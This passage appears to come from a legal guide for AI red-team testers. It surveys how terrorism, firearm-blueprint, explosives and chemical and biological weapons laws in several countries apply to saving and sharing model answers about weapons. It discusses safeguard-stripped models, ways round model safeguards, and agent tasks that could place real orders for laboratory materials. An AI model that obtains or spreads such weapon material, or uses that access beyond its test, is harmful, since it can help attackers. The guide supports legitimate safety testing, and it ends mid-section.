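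A colleague found the file on Yezza's computer, and the university called the police. Newman (2008) reports in *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law* that the university said there was "no reasonable rationale" for Yezza to have the document, since he was neither an academic nor a student. Sabir heard that police were outside Yezza's office and texted him, and the police then arrested Sabir too. The police held both men for six days and released them without charge. Newman found versions of the manual on an American website about disasters and on Amazon, where a copy cost $14.95.

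Times Higher Education reports that the authorities rearrested Yezza on immigration grounds immediately after his release and scheduled his deportation to Algeria, but an application for judicial review halted it. Nottinghamshire Police settled with Sabir for £20,000 in September 2011, according to Peace News' *£20,000 detention* (2011).

The research wording did not exist in 2008. Today Sabir would have an express defence, and Yezza could argue that he held the file for the purposes of Sabir's research. But the defence protects people from conviction, and neither man was tried. Police can still arrest someone they reasonably suspect of a section 58 offence, and can hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days before charge with a judge's approval. For a foreign employee, the immigration consequences may be as serious as the criminal case.

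Yezza's position should worry a testing team most. In many tests, files pass through people whose jobs give them no obvious reason to have them, such as an IT contractor, an office manager or a friend in another department with a faster computer. A colleague who finds a bomb-making transcript on their machine may well call the police, as the university did. A written note saying who may hold the files and why would help the team explain them before that happens.

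Public availability does not prevent a conviction either. According to Crimeline's *Bel*, a Manchester court sentenced a 25-year-old man to two years in custody in 2021 for possessing *The Anarchist's Cookbook*, which has been in print since 1971. In 2017 a Birmingham jury acquitted a student who printed part of the same book for a role-playing game. The different outcomes illustrate how much depends on the jury's view of the defendant.

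### Applying the offence to a saved answer

Suppose a tester in London asks a model how to make and use an explosive device, and the testing software saves a detailed answer. The table applies each element to that file.

| Element of section 58 | The saved answer |
|---|---|
| Collecting or making a record | Probably met, because the tester asked for the information and set the software to save it |
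| Possessing a document or record | Met once the tester knows about the file and can open it |
| Viewing or accessing online | Met if the tester opens a stored transcript through a browser; uncertain for an answer as it first appears |
| Information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Met if the answer gives practical help beyond general knowledge |
| Knowledge of the kind of information | Usually met, because the tester wrote the prompt or graded the answer |
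| Terrorist purpose | Not required |
| Reasonable excuse | Strong for documented research with a limited circle of readers; weaker for a private collection |

A professional test that draws out dangerous instructions will therefore often meet every element of the offence, and the tester must rely almost entirely on the excuse for protection. Under US nuclear law, by contrast, a tester who keeps an answer private has probably committed no offence to begin with.

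If the model refuses, there is no answer to possess. A prosecutor could in theory charge the tester with attempting to collect the information, since English law allows attempt charges for offences this serious. But it would be strange to prosecute someone whose prompt showed that the safeguards work.

Using human experts raises a separate issue, because section 54 of the same Act makes it an offence to give or receive instruction in making or using explosives, firearms, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A chemist who explains to the rest of the team why a model's answer would work may be giving such instruction. The tester has a simpler defence under section 54, which excuses people who acted wholly for a purpose other than terrorism. The same favourable burden of proof applies.

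### Hall's analysis of prompting and adapted models

*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) contains the fullest discussion of how these offences apply to AI. Hall distinguishes end users, who type the prompts, from upstream actors, who build, train, adapt or distribute the model. A safety tester may belong to both groups.

Hall first considers a "closed loop", his term for a private conversation with a chatbot that the user shows to nobody. Encouraging a chatbot to support terrorism is not a terrorism offence, because a chatbot is not a person and the user has not published anything to anyone else. The user may type anything unless they are preparing an attack or end up possessing instructional material. The second exception is the important one for testers, because their prompts are usually lawful but the replies they save may not be.

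Hall is clear that section 58 applies to information from generative AI as it does to information from anywhere else. His example is advice on carrying out a vehicle attack on a bridge. He adds that the offence of viewing material online, created in 2019, does not cover every interaction with a model, because the person must view or access "a document or record". This leaves some doubt about whether it covers a reply that appears on the screen and then vanishes. Hall suggests that prosecutions under section 58 may decline, since someone who can ask a chatbot has less need to keep a manual. This is of little help to testers, who need records of the answers to measure anything.

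Hall also thinks that a model itself can be a section 58 record if someone has specially adapted it to provide attack-planning information. He sees no reason to exclude the program merely because a user has to question it to get precise instructions. He compares it to an electronic key that opens a file of useful information. The House of Lords said in 2009 that section 58 could cover such a key.

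The comparison with a key is imperfect, because a key opens information that somebody has already written. But a court could reach Hall's conclusion without it, because a model trained to answer questions about attacks has obvious practical value to a terrorist. Hall's view is not binding, though he was the official Parliament relied on to review these laws. His view makes a specially prepared model riskier to possess than an ordinary one.

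Evaluators often use models with their safeguards removed, and only some of these may fit Hall's description of a model specially adapted for terrorism. If a developer removes a model's general tendency to refuse, it will answer questions about explosives, but also about drugs, insults and lock-picking, so it is hard to call it specially adapted for terrorism. A model that a tester has trained further on weapons documents, to find out how much it could learn, is much closer to Hall's description. Hall notes that people who use a model online may not possess it, so a tester can reduce the legal risk by leaving the adapted model on the developer's servers.

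Hall thinks that removing a model's safeguards is too remote from terrorism to justify criminal liability unless the person does it "specifically to enable terrorism content to be generated". Read literally, this exception covers the routine work of red-team testers. But Hall was discussing where liability might reasonably fall, not describing an existing offence. He concludes that, under current law, someone who merely develops a model capable of misuse commits no offence unless they intend to help terrorists, the model falls within section 58, or they believe that it will help someone commit certain offences.

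That last possibility comes from the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to encourage or assist another person's crime, even if nobody goes on to commit it. Intending to help is enough, and for some offences, including section 58, believing that the crime will happen is also enough. Hall gives the example of someone who creates a model designed to generate bomb-making manuals, believing that another person will use it for that purpose.

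A tester is most at risk under this rule when giving others an adapted model or a reliable way past a model's safeguards. If the tester shares these only with colleagues who have their own reasonable excuse, the tester can argue that no crime is expected. The 2007 Act also has a general defence for people who act reasonably. Posting either one on a public website is far harder to defend, particularly if the tester has written in the accompanying report that criminals are likely to use it.

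Hall doubts that the offences of receiving terrorist training apply to someone who teaches themselves with a general-purpose model, because those offences presuppose a human trainer. He makes an exception for a model that somebody has specially adapted to train terrorists.

His discussion of section 58 does not mention safety testers. He does worry that a new offence could be drafted so widely that it would catch someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire, and he warns that terrorism liability for developers could hinder innovation and drive talented people away from the UK. Those concerns apply at least as strongly to testers, but they are reasons for Parliament to write careful laws and do not give a tester a defence under the present law.

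### What has happened since Hall's 2025 report

*Terrorism Legislation* (Mahmood, 2025), the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament, announced the government's formal response on 11 December 2025. According to Hall's 2026 report, the government agreed to consider his main recommendation on AI, a possible offence aimed at people who create and distribute chatbots specially trained to promote terrorism. He had suggested modelling it on the offence of stirring up racial hatred, because it would be difficult to prove that someone designed a chatbot to produce the narrow kinds of content that terrorism law prohibits. The proposal concerns propaganda more than instructions, so it would not change the analysis of a saved weapons answer, but a team that trains an extremist chatbot to study radicalisation should watch for it.

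The 2026 report's discussion of chatbots does not propose a testing exemption. Hall planned one more annual report, on the digital side of terrorism. According to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, his term ended in November 2026 and Rupert Jones succeeded him.

### Who decides whether to prosecute

Under section 117 of the Act, reproduced in *Consent to prosecution* (2000), nobody can start a section 58 prosecution in England and Wales without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). Northern Ireland has an equivalent rule. If the offence appears to have happened outside the UK, or its purpose had some connection with another country's affairs, the Director needs the Attorney General's permission to consent. The British grader in San Francisco from the earlier example would have that additional protection.

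CPS's *Consents to Prosecute* explains that any Crown Prosecutor can give the Director's consent in many cases, unless a statute says otherwise, and section 117 does not. The consent requirement does not prevent an arrest or a search, because consent is only needed later.

Prosecutions for terrorist manuals are few but usually successful. Hall's 2026 report counts 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences in England and Wales in 2024. For eight of them, the main offence involved a terrorist manual. Only two of the 86 were acquitted. No prosecution of an AI safety tester appears to be on record, and prosecutors would have reason to avoid one, because the defendant could call the government's own AI testers to testify that the work is valuable. A professional with good records is therefore unlikely to be convicted, but an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them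 can be less sure of that.

### Laws that require a terrorist purpose or connection

Other countries have tried to punish people who gather weapon instructions for an attack without creating an offence as broad as section 58. The descriptions below follow their laws as of 2025. Germany was considering changes to its terrorism offences that year, so the text of its law needs checking especially carefully.

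Australia's Criminal Code comes closest to the British approach. Section 101.4 covers possessing a thing connected with preparation for a terrorist act, and section 101.5 covers collecting or making a document with the same connection. The prosecutor must prove that the person knew about the connection or was reckless about it, but need not identify a particular planned attack. Neither offence applies if the person did not intend to facilitate a terrorist act. The defendant must point to evidence that they lacked this intent, and the prosecutor must then disprove that claim.

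The Australian High Court enforced this requirement in *The Queen v Khazaal* (2012). Belal Khazaal had compiled other people's writings into a book that included methods of assassination. An appeal court overturned his conviction because it thought he had raised enough evidence of an innocent purpose, but the High Court found no such evidence and restored the conviction. A tester's plan, contract and emails should easily meet the requirement. Both offences apply to anyone anywhere in the world, but the Australian Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution of a foreigner for conduct wholly outside Australia.

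Under section 91 of Germany's Criminal Code, someone who obtains instructions for a serious act of violence against the state commits an offence only if they intend to commit such an act. A tester who saves a model's answer without that intention therefore doesn't commit an offence under this section. Promoting the instructions or making them available can be an offence even without that intention, if the circumstances of distribution are likely to encourage others to commit such violence. An exception protects research, teaching, reporting and lawful professional duties. It would probably cover a scientific paper that quotes a model's answer, though the quotation might still break another law.

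Article 575 of Spain's Criminal Code makes it an offence to train oneself in techniques such as making explosives or developing chemical or biological weapons, if the purpose is to become capable of committing a terrorist offence. The article also covers people who, for the same purpose, habitually visit websites or hold documents likely to incite others to join or assist a terrorist group. Spain has no express research exception, but a researcher without that purpose does not commit these offences.

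Italy created its offence in April 2025 through a security decree, which parliament confirmed that June. Article 270-quinquies.3 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who knowingly obtains or holds instructions for making or using weapons or dangerous chemical or bacteriological substances, or for violence or sabotage, with a terrorist purpose. The prohibited conduct is closer to that in section 58 than the Spanish offence's is, because possession is enough. The wording is awkward, and a prosecutor might argue that the terrorist purpose describes the violence in the instructions, not the aim of the person holding them. That reading would expose researchers to prosecution, but the article's title, which refers to possession for terrorist purposes, counts against it. Until the courts settle the point, testers in Italy should keep the same evidence of purpose as testers in the UK.

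Article 8 of EU Directive 2017/541 sets a common minimum for these European offences. It requires member states to criminalise receiving instruction on weapons, dangerous substances or similar techniques for the purpose of committing or contributing to a terrorist offence. According to the directive's introduction, this can include studying alone online, but not collecting materials for legitimate purposes, such as academic research. The introduction also states that courts may infer a terrorist intention from the type of material and how often the person consults it. On those two signs alone, a tester who sends a model thousands of questions about bombs would appear to have a terrorist intention, which is another reason to record the purpose of the testing beforehand.

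| Law | Act | Fault element | Research exception | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 58 | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing information useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of the document and the kind of information in it | Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses | Up to 15 years |
| Australia, section 101.4 | Possessing a thing connected with a terrorist act | Knowledge of the connection, or recklessness about it | None by name; no offence without intent to facilitate terrorism | Up to 15 years, or 10 for recklessness |
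| Australia, section 101.5 | Collecting or making a document connected with a terrorist act | As for section 101.4 | As for section 101.4 | As for section 101.4 |
| Germany, section 91 | Obtaining, promoting or sharing instructions for serious violence against the state | For obtaining, intent to commit such violence; for the rest, ordinary intent | Research and teaching, for promoting and sharing | Up to 3 years, or a fine |
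| Spain, article 575 | Training oneself in weapons techniques, or using material that incites support for terrorist groups | Purpose of becoming able to commit a terrorist offence | None | 2 to 5 years |
| Italy, article 270-quinquies.3 | Obtaining or holding instructions for weapons, violence or sabotage | Knowledge, with a terrorist purpose | None | 2 to 6 years |
| EU, Article 8 | Receiving instruction on weapons or similar techniques | Intent, for the purpose of a terrorist offence | The introduction excludes academic and research purposes | Left to member states |

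An employer cannot avoid section 58 by moving a test to Berlin or Madrid, because the section also applies to UK nationals and residents abroad. A German employee who lives in Berlin could save the answer there without committing an offence under German or UK law, but a British employee there would need a reasonable excuse for having the same file.

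## Checking laws on firearm files, explosives, and biological and chemical weapons

The type of weapon mostly determines which of the remaining laws apply. If a model produces a printable pistol design, possessing the file may be a crime even if the tester has no connection with terrorism and shows it to nobody. Laws on bomb-making instructions more often punish teaching and distribution, while the main biological and chemical weapons laws cover substances and what people do with them. Although nerve agents are far more dangerous than plastic guns, a transcript about them is therefore less of a legal risk than a gun file under most of these laws, with Australia an important exception.

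### Where a firearm file is itself illegal

Section 51F of New South Wales's Firearms Act does not require any intention to make a gun, and it can apply to a foreign company through a server in Sydney. The *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* defines a digital blueprint as any digital reproduction of "a technical drawing of the design of an object". The section covers only blueprints for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine.

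A model's written explanation of how a pistol works is probably not a blueprint, because it doesn't reproduce a drawing, but a design file that a model creates during an agent task very likely is. Computer code that draws a part only when somebody runs it is harder to classify. It counts as a blueprint under South Australia's offence, because the definition published by South Australia Police includes "any electronic coding".

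The New South Wales offence exempts licensed gun manufacturers and police staff doing their jobs. Anyone else has to prove a defence. One defence covers people who received a gun file unsolicited and took reasonable steps to get rid of it once they knew what it was. This could help a grader who finds one in a folder of chemistry answers, but not the tester who asked the model for it.

There is also a defence for conduct "of public benefit", but it covers only enforcing Australian laws, monitoring compliance with them, and the administration of justice, and the defendant's motives are irrelevant. A company that tests its model to comply with Californian or EU law therefore cannot use this defence. The realistic defence is the one for research, which requires the state's Attorney General to have approved the research in writing.

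The same 2015 Act created an identical offence for blueprints of "prohibited weapons", which include bombs, grenades, rockets and mines, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW. Someone testing a model's knowledge of improvised explosive devices should therefore also check whether this offence applies.

Singapore borrowed much of this wording. Its offence, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for manufacture of guns, etc*, also covers blueprints for a major part of a gun, such as the barrel, and has no public-benefit defence. It has applied since 1 July 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Overview of Gun Explosive Weapon Licences*. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act* describes the Act's offences as generally regulatory, "with no malicious intent", so a tester's good intentions are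 not a defence.

Researchers in Singapore can apply for a licence or for special approval from the Minister for Home Affairs. In *Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Bill*, a minister's speech to Parliament, Tan (2021) named scientific research as a legitimate reason to have a blueprint and said the law was not meant to impede it. Tan expected the conditions of approval to include keeping the files secure and away from people who aren't involved. This is encouraging for planned studies, but a tester whose model unexpectedly produces a gun file won't have approval yet.

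### Canada and the American states

Canada's offence depends on purpose, but it is awkwardly worded. Section 102.1 of the *Criminal Code* (1985, current to 17 March 2026) makes it a crime to possess or access computer data about a firearm that someone could use with a 3D printer "for the purpose of manufacturing or trafficking" an unauthorised gun. Grammatically, the quoted phrase could describe what the data can be used for rather than what the person intends, which would make the offence almost as broad as the one in New South Wales.

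Phaedra Glushek, a lawyer for Canada's Department of Justice, gave the narrower reading in parliamentary testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. She said that the offence requires a purpose of manufacturing and was not intended to cover simply possessing a schematic on a computer. A court would probably agree, since the broader reading would criminalise people with no interest in building a gun. Distributing the data is a crime only if the sender knows that somebody intends to use it for unauthorised manufacture or trafficking, and an ordinary grader does not know this.

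In May 2026, New York banned distributing or selling digital gun designs, but it banned possessing them only for people who intend to make guns or certain gun parts without a manufacturer's licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using Them* (2026). A tester there who saves a file and never prints it should therefore be safe from the possession offence. Emailing the file to an outside grader is riskier, because it may count as distribution whatever the grader plans to do with it.

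New Jersey's new law bars unlicensed people from possessing digital instructions for printing firearms, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. A reviewer should read the statute to see whether it requires intent to make a gun, since that would decide most testers' cases. Colorado's 2026 law on printed guns appears not to cover files. The gun-control group Everytown reports in *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 Into Law* that advocates are calling for a further law on possessing and distributing the files.

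These state laws may also face a First Amendment challenge. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld federal regulation of gun-making kits in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, but those kits contain physical parts. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* points out that the decision did not address whether blueprint code is closer to protected speech or to a gun component. The free-speech argument seems stronger for a written answer than for a file that a printer can turn into a gun without further human judgment, but it would not prevent an arrest in either case.

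### Australia's federal offences of 2026

Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* created federal offences for online weapon-making material that are much broader than the firearm-file laws. The Act followed the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, and the offences came into force on 18 February 2026.

The offences cover material that gives instructions for making or modifying a firearm or an "explosive or other lethal device", and material that "supports or facilitates" doing so. The Act takes its definition of an explosive or other lethal device from the 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. That definition includes devices that kill by releasing toxic chemicals, biological agents, toxins or radioactive material. The Act therefore applies to much CBRN testing, even though its title may suggest that it covers only guns.

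One offence is using the internet or a telephone network to access, send, publish or solicit such material. A prompt asking a model for instructions could count as soliciting. If the model refuses, there may be no material for the tester to have solicited, but a prosecutor could consider charging the tester with an attempt. A second offence is possessing or controlling the material as computer data after obtaining it over a network.

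For both offences, a prosecutor must prove that the person was at least reckless about whether the material was of the prohibited kind, but does not have to prove any plan to make a weapon. A tester who wrote the questions will find it hard to deny being at least reckless.

The definition removes two arguments that might work elsewhere. Material can qualify even if nobody could use it to make a working device, so a tester gains little from showing that the model's answer was wrong. A court can also consider several items together if that is reasonable, so a question sheet and an answer key stored in separate folders may count as instructions when combined, even if neither does alone.

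A tester who runs a downloaded model on an offline computer can argue that the answer never travelled over a network, but may have to prove it. The law presumes that the tester obtained the material over a network if the prosecutor proves that the tester possesses it as computer data and was reckless about its nature. The possession offence also covers material that people obtained before the law began, so old results need checking too.

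The best protection is an exception for scientific, academic or historical research. The conduct must be necessary for the research or assist it, and must be reasonable in the circumstances. The research does not need prior approval. The tester must point to some evidence that the exception applies, and the prosecutor must then prove that it does not. A well-designed company study could qualify as scientific research, but collecting alarming answers out of curiosity probably could not.

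Another exception covers conduct necessary for monitoring compliance with a law, including the law of a foreign country or part of one. A developer could argue that it needs a test to check its own compliance with California's SB 53. But "necessary" is a demanding standard, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe a particular test, so the research exception looks safer. Other exceptions cover public officials and individuals who assist them, if their conduct is reasonable. These should cover much of the work done for a government testing institute.

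The shooting association NRAA (2026) told its members that, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, Parliament did not intend the law to cover instructions on safely using and maintaining a firearm. That may help with general questions about guns, but not with questions about building one.

None of these exceptions applies to the state offences. A researcher in Sydney could be covered by a federal exception and still need the state Attorney General's approval for a gun blueprint. Other parts of Australia are adding their own offences. The Northern Territory Legislative Assembly's *Firearms Amendment Act 2026* (2026) covers possessing, producing and distributing blueprints. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Firearms (Public Safety) Amendment Bill 2026 Explanatory Statement* (2026) describes a proposed possession offence for the capital territory. A reviewer should check whether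 each law is in force.

The table compares the main offences. The Singapore penalty comes from the Singapore Police Force's *FAQ for GEWCA Regulatory Regime*.

| Law | File or material covered | Must the prosecutor prove a weapon-making purpose? | Protection for research | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, section 51F | Blueprint for printing or milling a firearm | No | Attorney General's written approval | 14 years |
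| Singapore, section 13 | The same, or for a major part of a gun | No | Licence or minister's written approval | 2 years |
| Canada, section 102.1 | Data for printing or milling a firearm or prohibited device | Probably | None by name | 10 years |
| Australia, federal offences of 2026 | Instructions and other material for making firearms, explosives and other lethal devices | No | Reasonable research, without prior approval | 5 years |

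### Teaching and distributing weapon instructions

The United States has no comparable federal offence of possessing bomb-making instructions. The main federal law on such instructions, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code, applies to people who pass them on. The rest of this section describes US, British, French and New Zealand law as of 2025, so a reviewer should check for later amendments.

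Section 842(p) covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. "Weapon of mass destruction" includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Doing this is an offense only if the person intends somebody to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

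Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999. Two years earlier, the Justice Department had advised Congress to limit any ban in roughly this way, partly because a ban on publishing the information for any purpose would probably violate the First Amendment. Under these limits, an ordinary test is well outside the offence. A tester who sends a transcript to a grader does not intend an attack and has no reason to think the grader is planning one. Publishing a dangerous answer online is not a crime under section 842(p) if the tester only foresees that a stranger might misuse it, but publishing it could violate another law.

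The prosecution of Jarrett Smith, a US soldier, shows the kind of conduct the section targets. Smith gave instructions for explosive devices to an undercover agent who had talked about an attack. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received 30 months in prison, although no attack was ever going to happen. A testing team comes closest to this risk when an outside recruit seems to intend to act on the answers. A team that suspects this should stop sharing material with the recruit immediately, because continuing could help a prosecutor prove that the team knew what the recruit intended.

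France's equivalent, Article 322-6-1 of the Penal Code, is stricter about distribution. It prohibits distributing, by any means, processes for making destructive devices from explosive, nuclear, biological or chemical materials, or from ordinary household, industrial or farm products. Prosecutors must prove that the person distributed the process knowingly, but not that they wanted anyone to use it. The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the person sent the process over an electronic network to an unspecified public.

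The article makes an exception for distribution "to professionals" but doesn't define the term. A tester in Paris who sends an answer about explosives to an explosives chemist has a good claim to the exception. Whether a software engineer who grades transcripts counts as a professional is less clear, and not all readers of a public report would qualify. Publishing the same transcript could therefore be an offence under French law but not under section 842(p). Keeping it in a private folder is not distribution in either country.

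### New Zealand's objectionable publications

New Zealand can punish possession of "objectionable" publications under its censorship law, the Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993. A publication is objectionable if it deals with matters such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that makes its availability likely to injure the public good. One factor is how far it promotes or encourages crime or terrorism. Bomb-making instructions can meet this definition, though a neutral technical answer may be harder to classify as objectionable than a manual that urges readers to attack someone.

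The basic possession offence in section 131 is one of strict liability, so not knowing that the publication was objectionable is no defence. The only penalty is a fine, of up to NZ$2,000 for an individual. Under section 131A, however, someone who knew or had reasonable cause to believe that the publication was objectionable faces up to ten years in prison. If a tester labels an answer "severe: usable attack instructions", the label is strong evidence for the more serious charge. Making an objectionable publication is also an offence, but it is unsettled whether the tester or the model made the text.

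The Act has no general defence for research, but a tester can argue that a publication does not meet the definition of "objectionable". Officials must consider its scientific or educational value, its purpose, and the people likely to receive it. A confidential transcript that three safety researchers can open is less likely to injure the public good than the same text posted on a forum. Researchers can also apply to the Classification Office for an exemption. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in March 2019, the Office banned the gunman's manifesto and said that journalists and academics could apply to hold it.

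The Act may also apply more easily to model weights than the UK's section 58 does. Its definition of a publication includes a computer file storing information that a computer can reproduce as words. Someone could argue that a model's weights fit this definition because a computer uses them to produce words. But "reproduce" suggests that the words were already recorded, so the argument is stronger for a model that has memorised a banned manual, as it is under section 58. No New Zealand court appears to have decided the point.

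### Why biological and chemical weapons laws mostly leave knowledge alone

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological or chemical weapon is also useful in medicine, farming and industry. The international treaties banning these weapons therefore focus on the materials and why people have them, as do the American and British laws that implement the treaties.

Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". That phrase excludes protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. Section 229 prohibits developing, making, possessing or using a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Under both laws, a document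 explaining how to make a substance does not count as the substance itself.

Jha, Salinas and Morstatter (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Analysis of Legal Understanding and Violations in LLMs*, based a test of Meta's Llama 3 on section 175. They had the model write short stories about people breaking the law, then asked it to identify the offences, supply technical details and judge whether those details could help someone commit a crime. The model gave detailed instructions in 80 percent of cases. That figure measures detail rather than accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the model could help make a weapon. The experiment produced only text and involved no biological agent or plan to make one, so it is hard to see how such a test could violate section 175.

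Jha and colleagues treat intent as essential to the offence, but this is true only of the main offence in section 175. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and a prosecutor does not have to prove a plan to use the agent as a weapon. Jha and colleagues also describe the model's failure to withhold instructions as a kind of recklessness that could help establish a guilty mind. But a model is not a legal person, and recklessness is not enough for either offence.

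The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining a biological agent or toxin "of a type and in a quantity" that has no peaceful justification. The word "quantity" suggests that Parliament meant a physical substance, which a transcript does not contain. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 similarly covers chemicals, munitions and equipment, with exceptions for peaceful and protective purposes. Both Acts carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

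It is somewhat unclear whether the word "develop" covers producing a design, since development usually begins with one. The doubt is greatest for delivery devices, because the 1974 Act separately prohibits developing equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and that part of the offence does not mention quantity. A prosecutor could argue that a detailed engineering drawing is an early stage of development, but would find it difficult to show that a tester who asked for the drawing, graded it and locked it away was developing anything.

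US courts may also be reluctant to read these statutes broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under section 229, the chemical weapons law, for spreading irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door handle, which caused a minor burn. The section's wording seemed to cover her conduct, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant it to apply to an ordinary local assault. The decision rested largely on the division of power between the federal government and the states, so it does not directly protect testers, but it suggests that judges will consider the law's purpose as well as its literal words.

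### Assistance, attempt and conspiracy

A person can be guilty of helping with a weapon without ever touching one. Section 229 makes it a crime to "assist or induce, in any way" another person to violate the ban on chemical weapons. Section 175 covers knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation, and general federal law covers helping an individual. In the UK, section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to help or encourage a foreigner abroad to do something that would breach the weapons laws, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

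All of these offences depend on someone else's weapons activity. An ordinary test involves no such person, since the tester interacts only with a model and the graders want to measure its answers. That changes if the tester sends a working design to someone they know has hostile plans. Correcting the model's mistakes first would make the help more substantial and the exchange harder to present as an evaluation.

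An attempt requires an intention to commit the full offence and conduct that goes far enough towards committing it, while conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. Researchers who agree to find out whether a model can design a weapon have not agreed to build one. Their protective purpose therefore shows that they lacked the intention the prosecutor has to prove.

A transcript may wrongly suggest that a tester intends harm. To learn how a model responds to an attacker, a tester may write a prompt in an attacker's voice, including a false account of a planned murder. To someone who reads it months later without the test plan, that prompt looks like a confession. A case number linking the transcript to an approved scenario would make this misunderstanding much less likely.

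A peaceful purpose also has to last, like a reasonable excuse under section 58. If someone finishes a genuine study and later decides to sell the best answers, the study's original purpose does not cover the sale. A peaceful purpose under section 175 or section 229 also does not satisfy other laws, such as the export controls on biological know-how or the terrorism offences of possessing instructions.

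### The Urbina study of toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, shows how far a computer experiment with drug-discovery software can go without producing a physical weapon. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. A Swiss government laboratory that studies protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies could affect the spread of such weapons.

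The company normally used its software to look for possible medicines and avoid toxic molecules, but for the experiment it searched for toxic ones. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the chosen score. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known agents.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules or work out how to make them, so the toxicity predictions were untested, and some of the molecules may have been impossible to produce. The experiment was good evidence that ordinary research software could quickly suggest dangerous candidates, but it did not show that someone could turn them into a weapon.

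Section 229 probably did not apply, because the company had descriptions of toxic chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves. A prosecutor might have argued that choosing candidate chemicals was the first step in developing a weapon. The company could have answered that it intended to warn people about the risk, which is a protective purpose, and that it stopped before doing any chemistry. Its invitation from a government laboratory would have been useful evidence of that purpose.

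The legal analysis would change if someone repeated the experiment today and also asked a language model for instructions for making the best candidate molecules. In Australia, those instructions could be material that supports making a lethal device, and the team would need the research exception. In France, publishing them could be an offence even in a paper written as a warning. A list of molecules alone is less likely to fall under either law because it does not explain how to make them.

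### When a test leaves text

Some evaluators test whether a model's instructions work in practice by ordering materials or having people carry out laboratory tasks. They can then no longer argue that their work involved only text, which is the best argument available under the biological and chemical weapons laws. The work can also require a license, even if its purpose is peaceful.

In the United States, a laboratory needs federal registration to possess "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins on an official list of serious threats. The rules can also cover genetic material that could produce an infectious virus or a working toxin from the list. Under section 175b of Title 18, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, whatever their research purpose. Under section 175c, producing or possessing smallpox virus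 without federal authority carries a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison.

British law also requires notice or a licence before a person holds certain materials. Under section 59 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the occupier of a building must notify the government before keeping or using certain pathogens and toxins there, unless the premises are exempt. The list includes genetic material associated with a listed organism's ability to cause disease, so the duty may cover a fragment that could never infect anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a person needs a licence to make, possess or use the most tightly controlled chemicals, even for a permitted purpose.

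Testers therefore need to treat an order for genetic material differently from a prompt. Before ordering, the team needs to know exactly what will arrive, which laboratory will receive it, and whether that laboratory has the necessary registration. A supplier may be willing to ship material that the buyer cannot lawfully possess. If an outside laboratory does the work, both it and the testing team need to understand who is responsible for the permissions.

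Agent tasks can cross this line by accident. A model with access to a payment card or a laboratory supplier account could place a real order while trying to complete a test. The tester might deny knowing about one unexpected purchase, but that denial would be much weaker if the test instructions had told the model to obtain biological material. Until the laboratory review is complete, the ordering tool should connect only to a simulated shop.

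Physical tests with explosives carry a similar risk. Under section 4 of the UK's Explosive Substances Act 1883, someone who knowingly makes or possesses an explosive in suspicious circumstances has to show a lawful purpose. In *R v Copeland* (2020), a majority of the Supreme Court held that experimenting for one's own education could be a lawful purpose. The ruling helps serious researchers, but it concerned small quantities of explosive, and the defendant still had to defend himself through the courts. Researchers also still need any permission required to make or store explosives.

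Approval to hold a firearm blueprint for research does not by itself authorise anyone to print it, even to test whether an AI model's design works. In New South Wales, making a gun without a licence or permit carries up to ten years in prison, or 20 if it is a pistol or a prohibited firearm, according to the Judicial Commission. Tan told Singapore's Parliament that unlicensed printing of a gun involves at least two offences, making the gun and possessing it.

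## Finding a defence, a licence or official permission

For each law that the test might break, the reviewer looks for a defence, licence or permission that makes the conduct lawful, or at least protects the people doing it. Each law needs its own search, because protection under one may not apply under another. A US export licence is not a defence to a charge under the UK's Terrorism Act, and a developer's consent is not a defence under that Act or US export law.

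### Ranking the protections

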